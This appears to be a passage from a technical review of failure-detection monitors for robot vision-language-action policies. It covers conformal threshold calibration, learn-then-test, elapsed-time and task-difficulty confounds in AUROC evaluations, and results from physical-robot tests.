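The six successful rollouts in the first section's example had maxima of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. If they were calibration rollouts and the target false-alarm rate were 30%, $k$ would be 5 and the threshold 0.50. A new successful rollout would then set off the alarm with probability 2/7, or 29%. A target of 15% gives $k = 6$ and a threshold of 0.70. A target of 10% gives $k = 7$, but there is no seventh value, so no finite threshold guarantees that rate.

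The extra 1 in $n+1$ matters when the sample is small. With 20 rollouts and a 5% target, the ordinary 95% quantile is the 19th-smallest score, and a new successful rollout has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of scoring above it. The formula gives the 20th-smallest score instead.

The calibration rollouts must also be separate from the training rollouts. A novelty score is usually lower on the data it was fitted to, so a threshold set on that data would be too low for new rollouts. Römer and colleagues used the same rollouts for both purposes because this worked well in their experiments, but they note that their guarantee strictly requires separate sets.

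### Why single steps are the wrong unit

A threshold that only 1% of steps exceed can flag far more than 1% of successful rollouts, because every step is a chance to set off the alarm. If the threshold is chosen by pooling the 2,000 scores from twenty rollouts of 100 steps, and steps are independent, it would flag $1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%$ of successful rollouts. Neighbouring scores are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it can't be determined from the pooled scores without knowing how they are related within each rollout.

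This similarity also invalidates the ranking argument. Ward and colleagues point out that the steps of one rollout are correlated and therefore not exchangeable. Using one summary score per rollout avoids the problem, because only the rollouts then need to be exchangeable.

Römer and colleagues compared three thresholds for their monitor, FIPER. One was set separately at each step and does not bound the false-alarm rate over the whole rollout. The table gives averages over five tasks and over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%.

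| Threshold | Bound for whole rollouts | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from the maxima | yes | 59% | 13% | 45% of the time limit |
| Time-varying band | yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Set separately at each step | no | 91% | 35% | 30% |

FIPER's best published results use the threshold set at each step, so the paper's false-alarm guarantee doesn't apply to them. The two thresholds that do have the guarantee also produced false-alarm rates above their targets. One likely reason is that most test rollouts took place under altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

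The false-alarm bound for two combined scores depends on how they are combined. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds at once, so its false-alarm rate can't exceed that of either score alone. In VLA-FAIL, either score can raise the alarm, so the two rates can add up. If each threshold has a 5% bound, the combined rate is only guaranteed to stay within 10%.

### Thresholds that change during the rollout

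Many scores rise during a rollout even when the robot succeeds. For example, the running sum in the MLP probe from *SAFE* can never fall. A constant threshold therefore has to be above the normal values at the end of a rollout, which makes it too high at the start.

*SAFE* and FIPER therefore use a time-varying band, a method called functional conformal prediction. In the version described by Römer and colleagues, one part of the calibration rollouts gives the average score $\mu(t)$ at each step. Each rollout $i$ in the other part is then reduced to its largest deviation from that average:

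$$R_i = \max_t \frac{\big|s_t^{(i)} - \mu(t)\big|}{w(t)}, \qquad \gamma_t = \mu(t) + q\,w(t)$$

The function $w(t)$ sets the relative width of the band at each step, and $q$ is chosen from the ranked $R_i$ as before. Each rollout again contributes one number, so the same ranking argument applies.

Suppose the average score rises from 0.1 to 0.6 during a successful rollout, and no success deviates from the average by more than 0.1. A constant threshold has to be about 0.7, while the band's upper edge starts at 0.2, so a score of 0.3 near the start would set off only the band. But the band needs more data. If the developer splits the calibration rollouts equally, a 5% target requires at least 38 successes, compared with 19 for a constant threshold.

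The band also compares rollouts at the same number of elapsed steps, which works badly when tasks differ greatly in length. If one task takes 60 steps and another takes 400, the average at step 50 mixes rollouts that are nearly finished with rollouts that have barely begun. If the score rises with progress, deviations from that average are large and the band has to be wide for both tasks. After step 60, the short rollouts have no scores, so the developer has to extend them, perhaps by repeating the last value. The threshold then depends partly on that choice, and there is no data beyond the longest successful rollout.

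A constant threshold avoids this alignment problem, so it is safer for a monitor like VLA-FAIL that covers many tasks. But it can be too high for short tasks if long ones produce the highest scores.

### How many rollouts calibration needs

A threshold exists only if $k \le n$, which requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ successful rollouts. That is 9 for a 10% target, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. Römer and colleagues had ten calibration rollouts for each of their two physical tasks, which is enough to guarantee a 10% target with a constant threshold, but not the lower targets included in their averages.

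A developer with the minimum number of calibration rollouts still doesn't know the false-alarm rate precisely. With 20 rollouts and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest of the 20 rollouts' maximum scores, and the false-alarm rate averages 1/21, or about 4.8%, over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The rate with the one set they have may be higher or lower.

The spread can be calculated. Take the score level that a share $x$ of all successful rollouts would exceed. The true false-alarm rate is above $x$ only if all 20 calibration maxima happened to fall below that level:

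$$P(\text{rate} > x) = (1-x)^{20}$$

This probability is 5% at $x = 0.14$, so one calibration set in twenty gives a false-alarm rate above about 14%. The developer can't tell from the calibration scores whether theirs is one of them. With 100 rollouts, one set in twenty gives a rate above about 9%.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits false alarms on successful rollouts that resemble the calibration rollouts. It doesn't limit missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed rollouts. A monitor that outputs random numbers can satisfy the bound as well as a good monitor can. The bound also doesn't limit how late the alarms come.

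The bound also applies to the mixture of tasks as a whole. If a robot performs ten tasks equally often, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can mean a rate of 50% on one task and zero on the other nine. An operator who uses the robot mainly for that task would get false alarms on about half of the successful runs. Preventing this requires calibrating separately for each task, with at least 19 successful runs of each for a 5% target.

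### Learn-then-test

Podolinsky and colleagues also sought a guarantee on missed failures. For VLA-TuG, their probe for early detection, they required a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ and an alarm by the onset of failure in at least a share $\beta$ of failures. The guarantee on missed failures requires failed rollouts with labelled onsets. Their simulated calibration sets contained 66–90 successes and 92–120 failures.

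They chose the threshold with learn-then-test, a statistical method for finding settings that meet several requirements at once. For each of 181 candidate thresholds, the method tests the hypothesis that the threshold violates at least one requirement. With $n_s$ successes, of which $a$ set off an alarm, and $n_f$ failures, of which $m$ had no alarm by their onset, the two p-values are

$$p_1 = P\big(\text{Bin}(n_s, \alpha) \le a\big), \qquad p_2 = P\big(\text{Bin}(n_f, 1-\beta) \le m\big)$$

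Here $\text{Bin}(n, r)$ is the number of events in $n$ independent trials with probability $r$ each. The method accepts a threshold only if both p-values are at most 0.0025. Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so the method sets this limit by dividing a total error probability of 10% among 40 starting points in the list of candidates. With at least 90% probability, every accepted threshold meets both requirements on rollouts like those used for calibration. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

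These tests are strict. With 80 successful runs and a 20% false-alarm target, a threshold passes only if it flags 6 or fewer of those runs (7.5%).

Podolinsky and colleagues compared the method with the two conformal thresholds in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, each with a different data split or probe initialisation. The table shows three of their seven false-alarm targets. At the 20% target, learn-then-test also guaranteed that the probe would catch 35% of failures by their onset, and at the 40% target, 55%. The learn-then-test results cover only the runs in which it found a threshold.

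| False-alarm target | Method | Runs with a threshold | Target met, familiar tasks | Target met, unseen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Failures caught by onset, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Learn-then-test | none reported | | | | |
| 10% | Maximum | 14 | 57% | 50% | 16% | 35% |
| 10% | Time-varying band | 14 | 71% | 36% | 15% | 26% |
| 20% | Learn-then-test | 7 | 100% | 71% | 16% | 37% |
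| 20% | Maximum | 14 | 57% | 21% | 37% | 62% |
| 20% | Time-varying band | 14 | 79% | 21% | 31% | 47% |
| 40% | Learn-then-test | 10 | 100% | 60% | 43% | 67% |
| 40% | Maximum | 14 | 64% | 0% | 70% | 85% |
| 40% | Time-varying band | 14 | 64% | 0% | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports no results for learn-then-test at the 10% target because the method couldn't guarantee even a 10% share of early detections in half of the runs.

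On familiar tasks, the maximum threshold had an average false-alarm rate of 19%, within the 20% target, but only 57% of runs met the target. Conformal calibration guarantees only the average, so individual runs will fall above and below it. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that missing the target this often can create a false sense of safety. This criticism is fair only if users take the guarantee to apply to each calibration set.

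On unseen tasks, none of the three guarantees holds formally. Learn-then-test met its targets more often mainly because its thresholds are stricter. With a 20% target, its false-alarm rate on familiar tasks averaged only 10%. The maximum threshold with a 10% target gave almost the same results on unseen tasks, with 16% false alarms and 35% of failures caught by their onset. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by giving the simpler method a lower target. Learn-then-test still has the advantage of setting no threshold when the data can't support both requirements. The percentages are rough because the 14 runs contain only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

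The two guarantees also give a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real. If a share $p$ of all rollouts fail, this bound is

$$\frac{\beta p}{\beta p + \alpha(1-p)}$$

The policy failed in about 58% of the LIBERO-X rollouts, so with $\alpha = 20\%$ and $\beta = 35\%$, at least 71% of alarms should be real. For a policy that fails only 10% of the time, the same guarantees lower that minimum to 16%.

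### When the target fails on new tasks

The ranking argument holds only if the new rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts. In the worked example, the threshold for a 15% target was 0.70. If an unfamiliar kitchen raised the scores of all six successes by 0.35, three would exceed the threshold, and the false-alarm rate would be 50%. AUROC might not reveal the problem, since the ranking could stay the same.

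*RESCUE* reports a shift of this kind with a probe modelled on *SAFE* and a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA. It set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but on tasks held out from the probe's training, the monitor flagged 26.5% of successful rollouts, averaged over three seeds. A simpler monitor, which measures the time since the gripper last moved noticeably, had a false-alarm rate of about 7% at the same 5% target, but its validation and test sets contained the same tasks.

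The monitors in that comparison differ, so it doesn't isolate the effect of new tasks. The LIBERO-X results are better evidence because they use the same kind of probe throughout. At the 20% target, the maximum threshold's false-alarm rate rose from 19% on familiar tasks to 37% on unseen ones.

Familiar tasks can also drift away from the calibration data. Ward and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold in long-term use because of changes in the environment, different behaviour by human operators, hardware wear or sensor drift, and they recommend refitting the threshold. Refitting it on successful rollouts from the new conditions restores the guarantee, but for a 5% false-alarm target, the robot has no threshold with a valid guarantee until it has completed at least 19 such rollouts.

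### Calibrating on perturbed scenes and instructions

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to prepare the monitor for changed conditions by adding contrast sets, which are versions of familiar tasks with controlled changes. In simulation, one kind of change adds objects to a LIBERO scene without blocking the robot's usual path or changing the task. The other rewords the instruction. A language model wrote three paraphrases for each task, such as "grab" instead of "pick up", and kept the object and goal the same.

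The policy then attempts each changed task, because its actions and activations may differ from those in the original rollout. To avoid near-duplicates in the training data, the researchers reject a new rollout if its gripper path is too similar to that of an accepted rollout with the same task and outcome. They train a *SAFE*-style probe on both original and changed rollouts, and use both kinds to calibrate its time-varying band.

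The test used 2,406 rollouts from LIBERO-Plus for each policy. The table gives F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of failures caught (recall). Each value is an average over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%.

| Monitor | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Original rollouts only | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Contrast sets in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 |
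| Contrast sets in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Contrast sets in both | 0.75 | 0.87 |

These averages include targets that no operator would choose. For π0, the F1 scores at individual targets also let us calculate the false-alarm rates. π0 failed in 36% of the test rollouts, and Rajaprakash and colleagues report that its probes caught essentially all failures at every target. Any shortfall in F1 must therefore come from false alarms, which gives the following approximate rates.

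| Target | Original rollouts only | Contrast sets in both |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% |

At the two lower targets, the method roughly halved the false alarms with no apparent loss of detections. But at the 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate was still about twice the target.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC", which for π0 rose from 0.33 to 0.45 with the full method. This is the area under only the part of the curve that the conformal targets cover, so it can't be compared with an ordinary AUROC, for which 0.33 would be worse than chance. A monitor that always predicts failure scores 0 on this measure, because its false-alarm rate never changes.

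With π0, detection stayed near 100%, so the area is about the width of the range of false-alarm rates. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the false-alarm rate rose from 27% to 59% with the original rollouts and from 13% to 58% with the full method. The widths are 0.32 and 0.45, which match the reported scores apart from rounding. The gain is real, but it comes from fewer false alarms at the low end of the range. With detection this high, the areas under the complete curves would be at least about 0.73 and 0.87.

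The evidence for OpenVLA is weaker. The policy failed in 71% of the test rollouts, so always predicting failure already gives an F1 of 0.83. The full method raised the partial area from 0.59 to 0.80, but this gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At the 5% target, adding contrast sets only to the training data gave the best F1, at 0.93, compared with 0.86 for both the original monitor and the full method. Adding them only to the calibration data reduced F1 to 0.81. This is below the score for always predicting failure, so the monitor must have missed some failures, probably because successes under difficult conditions had higher scores and raised the threshold.

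Adding more kinds of change didn't reliably help either. The experiments included different lighting, different table textures, passive-voice instructions and instructions with a negation, but pooling these variations generally gave a lower F1 than the original combination of extra objects and paraphrases. The developer therefore has to guess which changes matter, and collecting the rollouts takes extra time.

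Even guessing the kinds of change correctly doesn't restore the guarantee, because their proportions matter too. Suppose half of the calibration successes come from tidy scenes and half from cluttered ones, and all the false alarms occur in clutter. An overall false-alarm rate of 5% then becomes 10% for a robot that works only in cluttered rooms. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves calibration in practice but doesn't make its formal guarantee hold under arbitrary changes.

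## What detection scores measure, and the role of elapsed time

Most tests so far compare failed rollouts with successful ones, and in most of these tests the two groups also differ in length. A successful rollout stops when the robot completes the task, while a failed one usually runs to the time limit. Any score that grows with time will therefore end higher in failed rollouts, whatever the robot is doing.

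Suppose successful rollouts never take more than 100 steps and failed ones run to the time limit of 220. A monitor that flags every rollout still running at step 150 catches all the failures and never flags a success. Its balanced accuracy is 100%, although it uses no camera images, activations or actions.

### The clock baseline and its limit

Li and colleagues use a clock as a baseline monitor. It scores a rollout only by its elapsed steps, without any sensor data. They apply the same calibration, alarm rule and accuracy measures to it as to the monitor they are auditing.

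The lengths of the rollouts limit how well a clock can do. Let $F_S(\tau)$ be the share of successful rollouts that last at most $\tau$ steps, and $F_F(\tau)$ the same share for failed ones. If steps count from zero, a clock that goes off at step $\tau$ raises an alarm on exactly those rollouts that last more than $\tau$ steps. It catches a share $1 - F_F(\tau)$ of the failures and leaves alone a share $F_S(\tau)$ of the successes, so its balanced accuracy is

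$$\frac{1}{2}\big[1 - F_F(\tau) + F_S(\tau)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\,(1 + D^+), \qquad D^+ = \max_\tau \big[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\big]$$

A clock reaches this ceiling by going off at the step where the gap between the two distributions is largest.

In an invented example, five successful runs last 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 steps. Of five failed runs, four reach the 60-step limit and one ends at step 35 because of a safety stop.

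| Alarm step $\tau$ | $F_S(\tau)$ | $F_F(\tau)$ | Gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The largest gap is 0.6, so no clock can have a balanced accuracy above 0.8 on these rollouts.

Anyone can compute the ceiling from rollout lengths and outcomes before running any monitor. But the ceiling uses the alarm step that works best on the test rollouts, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. A calibrated clock uses only the lengths of successful calibration rollouts. With a constant threshold and a 5% false-alarm target, the clock raises an alarm once a rollout has lasted longer than about 95% of those calibration rollouts.

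Faster policies can make the problem worse. If successes get shorter while failures still run to the same limit, $F_S$ rises at some steps and falls at none, so the ceiling stays the same or rises.

### How a constant probe becomes a clock

Some monitors have elapsed time built into their scores. The MLP probe in *SAFE* adds up one output per query. Suppose the probe learned nothing and always outputs the same value $c$, so that $\sigma(g(e_\tau)) = c$. Then

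$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} c = c\,t$$

The highest score in a rollout of $T$ queries is $cT$, so the maximum ranks rollouts only by length. Calibration doesn't correct this. If the successful calibration rollout at the chosen rank lasted $L$ queries, the threshold is $cL$. The alarm then goes off when $ct > cL$, or $t > L$, just as the calibrated clock's would.

The score that Bhardwaj and colleagues use compares the estimated share of the task remaining with a schedule. If the estimate is always $k$, the score is

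$$s_t = k - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right) = (k-1) + \frac{t}{\mu_T}$$

This also rises steadily with time, and $k$ cancels in calibration in the same way. With the LSTM probe in *SAFE*, by contrast, a constant output gives a constant score and an AUROC of 0.5. But an LSTM has memory, so it could learn to count steps.

The published probes may still be informative. In successful rollouts, an accurate progress probe cancels the effect of elapsed time on the score, because its estimate falls as fast as the schedule. But the algebra shows that a useless probe can have a high AUROC over whole rollouts. It also weakens one argument for the progress probe, that it kept an AUROC of 0.900 on tasks it hadn't trained on. A clock needs no training, so it would also carry over to new tasks if successful rollouts take about as long on them.

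The probe's training labels are also based on elapsed time. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) tests π0.5 with the same kind of label and finds that the decoded progress changes when the instruction changes. This is partial evidence that such a probe measures more than elapsed time.

### Audits of published tests

Li and colleagues audited FIPER, a monitor from Römer and colleagues, by running its official code on the released rollouts. They reproduced the published accuracy to within 0.05 on all five tasks, then added elapsed time to the comparison. The table gives balanced accuracy. The first three tasks are simulated, and the last two used physical robots and have only 20 test rollouts each.

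| Task | FIPER | Calibrated clock | Ceiling for any clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.759 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.992 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.995 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped object into place, every failure ran to the limit of 38 steps. FIPER and the clock both detected nearly all the failures, but FIPER also wrongly flagged 56% of the successes, while the clock flagged only 6%.

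FIPER clearly beat the clock on Stacking because of how the threshold was set. Under FIPER's time-varying threshold, a clock can go off only after it passes the length of the longest successful calibration run, and on Stacking the clock never went off. A clock set to the 95th percentile of successful calibration lengths would have caught 99% of the failures and flagged 3.5% of the successes.

Most of the data that other groups have released could have the same confound. The clock's ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 sets of rollouts from FIPER, Sentinel and *SAFE*. These sets are far from independent, since 13 of the 21 are variants of the PushT task. In the other four, successful rollouts mostly continued to the limit as well.

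Li and colleagues then tested the cause directly. They ran GR00T for 816 new fixed-length rollouts on four SimplerEnv tasks, and scored the same rollouts again as if each had stopped at success. Changing only the stopping rule raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965. They point out that this result is nearly certain in advance if successes finish before the limit. It confirms the mechanism, but it can't show how much any particular monitor benefits from it.

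Their audit of Sentinel, Agia and colleagues' system, includes 20 rollouts of a physical robot pushing a chair. The ten successes ended after 12 to 24 steps and the ten failures after 40 to 84, so the two groups don't overlap. A clock calibrated with Sentinel's own rule went off at step 24. It caught all ten failures and flagged two successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. The versions of STAC, Sentinel's measure of disagreement between successive chunks, scored 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-4o, which judged the robot's progress from video, scored 0.95 by catching nine failures with no false alarms. With so few rollouts, its lead over the clock could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.20.

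In its main setting, Sentinel compares a running sum of disagreement with a threshold. If the disagreement stayed constant, the sum would measure only elapsed time, for the same reason as in *SAFE*.

*RESCUE* found the same problem in its own data. All 262 failures in its simulated rollouts were timeouts at 220 steps, so a score that only counted action chunks had an AUROC of 1.000 on every split. A monitor that tracked the time since the gripper last moved noticeably had an AUROC of 0.979 over full rollouts, but only 0.637 when the researchers restricted it to an early window for each task. Most of its apparent accuracy therefore came from steps that successful rollouts never reach.

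### Why elapsed time is still valid evidence

Elapsed time is available while the robot is working, so a monitor can legitimately use it. If a robot has spent twice as long as usual handling a cup, an operator has good reason to look. Tracking time also takes almost no computation, so its accuracy is a sensible minimum for any other monitor to beat. It is a mistake to credit images or activations with accuracy that elapsed time alone would have provided.

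There is also good evidence that some monitors respond to more than elapsed time. Li and colleagues measured the share of FIPER's correct alarms that came after the time by which 95% of successful calibration runs had finished. It was 3% on Stacking, 21% on PushT and 22% on Sorting, but 70% on PushChair. Early alarms can still be false, however. On PushT, FIPER flagged more than half of the successful runs.

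In *RESCUE*, restricting the scores to the early window revealed differences between the monitors. The time since the last movement stayed significantly better than chance in only one of four sets of rollouts. Probes modelled on *SAFE* did so in all three sets used to test them, so rollout length can't be the probes' only source of information.

Another test compares only rollouts still running at the same moment, so elapsed time can't distinguish them. A score based on the distance between GR00T's camera images and those of earlier successes had an AUROC of 0.73 a quarter of the way to the limit, 0.76 halfway and 0.68 at three quarters. In the chair-pushing data, a similar score had an AUROC of 0.94 over the first 12 steps, before any rollout had ended.

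Much of this remaining signal may not require a camera. For a stricter test, Li and colleagues collected 1,248 new rollouts of two tasks with all models fixed in advance. At a quarter of the limit, a model that used the robot's joint positions, movements and past commands had an AUROC of 0.772. Adding the image-distance score raised it by 0.0035, far below the 0.02 they had set beforehand as the minimum useful gain. But the commands come from a policy that takes the images as input, so they carry some visual information. A single distance score is also a much poorer summary of the scene than a VLA's activations, so the result is weak evidence about probes.

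### Comparing rollouts at equal times

The simplest correction is to cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one, as *SAFE* does before computing AUROC. This cut can change the scores a lot. On the released π0-FAST rollouts, it lowered the AUROC of the highest token surprise from 0.88 to 0.63 and that of the highest token entropy from 0.81 to 0.54.

The drawback is that one quick success determines how much of every rollout is scored. On four of FIPER's five tasks, the shortest rollout covers only 16–24% of the longest one. If the robot drops the cup halfway through, the drop is cut from the data, and a monitor that would have recognised it immediately gets no credit. An AUROC computed this way measures early forecasting more than detection.

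The alternative is to choose several fixed times and, at each one, compare only the rollouts that are still running. Li and colleagues use the highest score before step $L$, written $S_i(L)$, and compute

$$\text{AUC}_L = P\big(S_i(L) > S_j(L) \;\big|\; i \text{ fails},\; j \text{ succeeds},\; T_i > L,\; T_j > L\big)$$

with ties counting as half. Within a task, a clock gives every remaining rollout the same score, so its value is exactly 0.5. By this kind of comparison, FIPER's balanced accuracy at a quarter of the limit was 0.55 on Sorting, 0.60 on Stacking and 0.53 on PushT. The last figure is within the range of chance.

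This method uses later evidence, but few successful rollouts are still running at later steps. In the invented example, three successes and five failures are still running after step 30, and one success and four failures after step 50. In the chair-pushing data, only two successes were still running at a quarter of the longest rollout's length. An earlier test by Li and colleagues with 416 new rollouts did not meet its own entry requirement because one of the four tasks had four remaining successes instead of the required five. The remaining successes are also the slow ones, so the comparison changes slightly from one time point to the next.

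How monitors are compared can change which one looks best. On Sorting, Li and colleagues picked a monitor using half of the test rollouts and tested it on the other half. When they picked by accuracy at a quarter of the limit, held-out accuracy at that point was 0.045 higher than when they picked by accuracy over full rollouts. Picking by accuracy on truncated rollouts, which is a simpler correction, worked equally well.

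### Metrics that reward early alarms

Instead of removing late steps, a metric can give less credit for late alarms, as in the evaluation of *ReAP*. FIPER's time-weighted accuracy (TWA) does this with $d_i$, the time of the alarm as a fraction of the longest rollout:

$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_F}\sum_{i \text{ caught}} (1 - d_i) \;+\; \text{share of successes left alone}\right]$$

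In the invented example, the best clock raises its alarm at step 50 of a rollout whose last step is 59, so each detected failure counts as only 0.15. Its TWA is (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.46, which is worse than the 0.5 scored by a monitor that never raises an alarm.

| Task | FIPER's TWA | Calibrated clock | Ceiling for any clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.520 |
| Stacking | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.646 |
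| PushT | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.570 |
| Pretzel | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| PushChair | 0.836 | 0.833 | 1.000 in balanced accuracy, 0.833 in TWA |

The calibrated clock was never significantly better than FIPER on this measure, and it was clearly worse on Stacking and Pretzel. But a clock with the best possible alarm step would have beaten FIPER on Stacking and PushT.

TWA also depends on the time limit. If the four long failures in the example had run for 120 steps instead of 60, the same clock, going off at the same moment, would have a TWA of 0.63. A longer limit makes the same alarm count as earlier. This probably explains why the clock did so well on PushChair, where failures lasted much longer than successes.

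How often a monitor runs matters too. In the chair-pushing data, the clock had a TWA of 0.757 and GPT-4o had 0.745. When Li and colleagues let the clock raise an alarm only when they queried GPT-4o, its TWA fell to 0.643. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Seligmann and colleagues propose a measure that, unlike TWA, doesn't require choosing a threshold. For each failed rollout, the penalised detection time is the fraction of the time limit that has passed when the monitor raises an alarm. A missed failure counts as 1 because reaching the time limit would reveal it anyway. They compute the precision and the average penalised detection time over all failures at every threshold, then keep the thresholds that no other threshold beats on both. The area under the resulting curve is AUCPDT, which needs no onset labels and is better when lower.

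The table compares it with the area under the precision-recall curve, which ignores timing. The figures are averages for X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus.

| Monitor | Precision-recall area (higher is better) | AUCPDT (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| STAC, 32 samples | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Consistency of successive chunks | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| VLA-FAIL, both scores combined | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 0.20 |

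Ranking the methods by how early they warn of failure nearly reverses their ranking by accuracy. STAC separates failures from successes almost perfectly but detects failures late, while the distance score makes more errors but gives earlier warnings.

AUCPDT reduces the credit for waiting but doesn't remove it. In *RESCUE*, a clock that raised an alarm at a fixed step scored significantly better than the reference value for AUCPDT in three of four sets of rollouts. Like the precision-recall area, AUCPDT can't be compared between policies with different failure rates.

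### When a score reflects the difficulty of the task

Even when all rollouts of a task have the same length, pooling tasks can produce a high AUROC for a monitor that uses no information about the robot's behavior. Suppose a policy fails at 90% of its attempts at one task and 10% at another, with equally many attempts at each. A monitor that gives every attempt at the hard task a score of 1 and every attempt at the easy task a score of 0 has an AUROC of 0.5 within each task. Its AUROC over both tasks is 0.90, because most failures come from the hard task and most successes from the easy one.

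This happens in the π0-FAST rollouts from *SAFE*. After the rollouts of each task were cut to equal length, a clock had the same score for all of them, but its AUROC pooled across tasks was still 0.59, because the length of the shortest rollout and the failure rate both vary by task. A single task produced the effect. All 50 attempts at it failed, so its rollouts kept their full length. Without that task, the clock's AUROC was 0.45.

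Task difficulty predicts failure much better than the remaining information about elapsed time does. Li and colleagues estimated each task's failure rate from four fifths of the rollouts and used that rate to score the rest, which gave an AUROC of 0.84. Adding elapsed time didn't improve the AUROC. A pooled AUROC on familiar LIBERO-10 tasks therefore needs to be well above 0.84 to be good evidence that a monitor tracks the current attempt.

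The remedy is to compute AUROC within each task and average the results, or to balance successes and failures in every task. Both methods need enough successes and failures in each task. In this data, three of the ten tasks had fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, and Li and colleagues left those tasks out of the average.

### Settings chosen on the test data

A monitor has settings besides its threshold, such as its window, the number of recent steps over which it adds up scores. FIPER's published results use the window and threshold type that gave the highest average TWA on the test rollouts themselves. Some of the chosen settings' advantage over the others will be luck, especially when a task has only 20 test rollouts.

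To estimate the effect of choosing settings on test data, Li and colleagues split the test rollouts in two, chose the settings on one half, measured the result on the other and then swapped the halves. FIPER's TWA fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on Pretzel, while its balanced accuracy hardly changed. The average drop is larger than FIPER's lead over the clock on Sorting or PushT, though the clock's settings were also chosen on test data.

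### High AUROC and frequent warnings

A monitor can rank moments accurately by how close they are to failure and still interrupt the robot repeatedly. Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe on OpenVLA's activations to recognise the last 20 steps before a logged failure, but tested it on recognising the last 15. Its AUROC was 0.972 within failed rollouts where the camera images were partly covered. They then set a warning threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores on unaltered images. At that threshold, the probe started 3.3 separate warnings per attempt in the same failed rollouts.

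Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA succeeded in only 57% of rollouts with unaltered images. But each failed rollout has only one logged failure, so most of the warnings can't have come shortly before one.

A probe can have an excellent AUROC even when most of its warnings are false, mainly because the steps just before a failure are rare. In a hypothetical rollout of 500 steps where 16 count as positive, a probe that flags 90% of the positive steps and 5% of the others will flag about 14 steps correctly and 24 wrongly. Precision reflects this problem better, and the average precision of the probe from Mahato and Ren was only 0.35.

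Even the AUROC of 0.972 is probably too high for new rollouts, because the probe learned from attempts at the same tasks, with the same starting layouts and random seed as the test rollouts. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689, although the layouts still matched. Elapsed time may also contribute to these scores. If a failed rollout has no drop, wrong object or stall, the logged failure is the timeout. The positive steps are then the last ones, so ranking steps by elapsed time would separate them perfectly within that rollout.

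Conformal calibration on whole rollouts would set a higher threshold, so the probe would interrupt fewer successful attempts but miss more failures. An AUROC computed over single steps doesn't show how many more it would miss.

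## Tests on physical robots

Most results so far come from simulators, where the program checks whether a task succeeded and resets the scene immediately. On a physical robot, lighting changes, objects slip or break, and a person has to judge the outcome and reset the scene. Each rollout therefore takes more time and labor. The five hardware tests in this table differ in how their failures arose.

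| Study | Robot and policy | Tasks | Rollouts | How failures arose | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Franka Panda; π0-FAST | 13 | 780, half of them failures | policy not fine-tuned for the tasks | AUROC 0.87 on familiar tasks, 0.64 on new ones |
| Seligmann and colleagues | one arm; π0.5 and X-VLA | 6 | 1,207 | mostly altered scenes | 33–100% of failures caught, 0–33% false alarms |
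| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Franka Research 3; π0.5 | 6 | 120, half of them failures | fine-tuned policy's own errors | AUROC over single moments from 0.26 to 0.92, depending on the task |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues | Franka; π0 and π0-FAST | pick-and-place and new tasks | 148 per policy for training and calibration, plus test rollouts | new objects, clutter, lighting and starting positions | F1 0.54 and 0.81; constant alarms would score 0.73 and 0.77 |
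| Zhang and colleagues | ReactorX-200; ACT, π0.5 and SmolVLA | 3 | | long tasks | AUROC 0.93 with ACT, 0.87 with π0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Franka; GR00T | 1 | | picking up three toys | AUROC 0.89 |

All five studies evaluated their monitors on recorded rollouts. They ran the monitors several times over the same recordings, with different data splits or random seeds, so the reported alarms can't have changed what the robot did.

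### New tasks on one arm

The hardware test in *SAFE* prevents a monitor from scoring well by using only elapsed time or only the identity of the task, which is possible in many simulated tests. All rollouts of a task ran for the same number of steps, between 200 and 500 depending on the task, whether or not the robot had finished. Each task has 30 successes and 30 failures. Either kind of monitor would therefore have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on held-out tasks.

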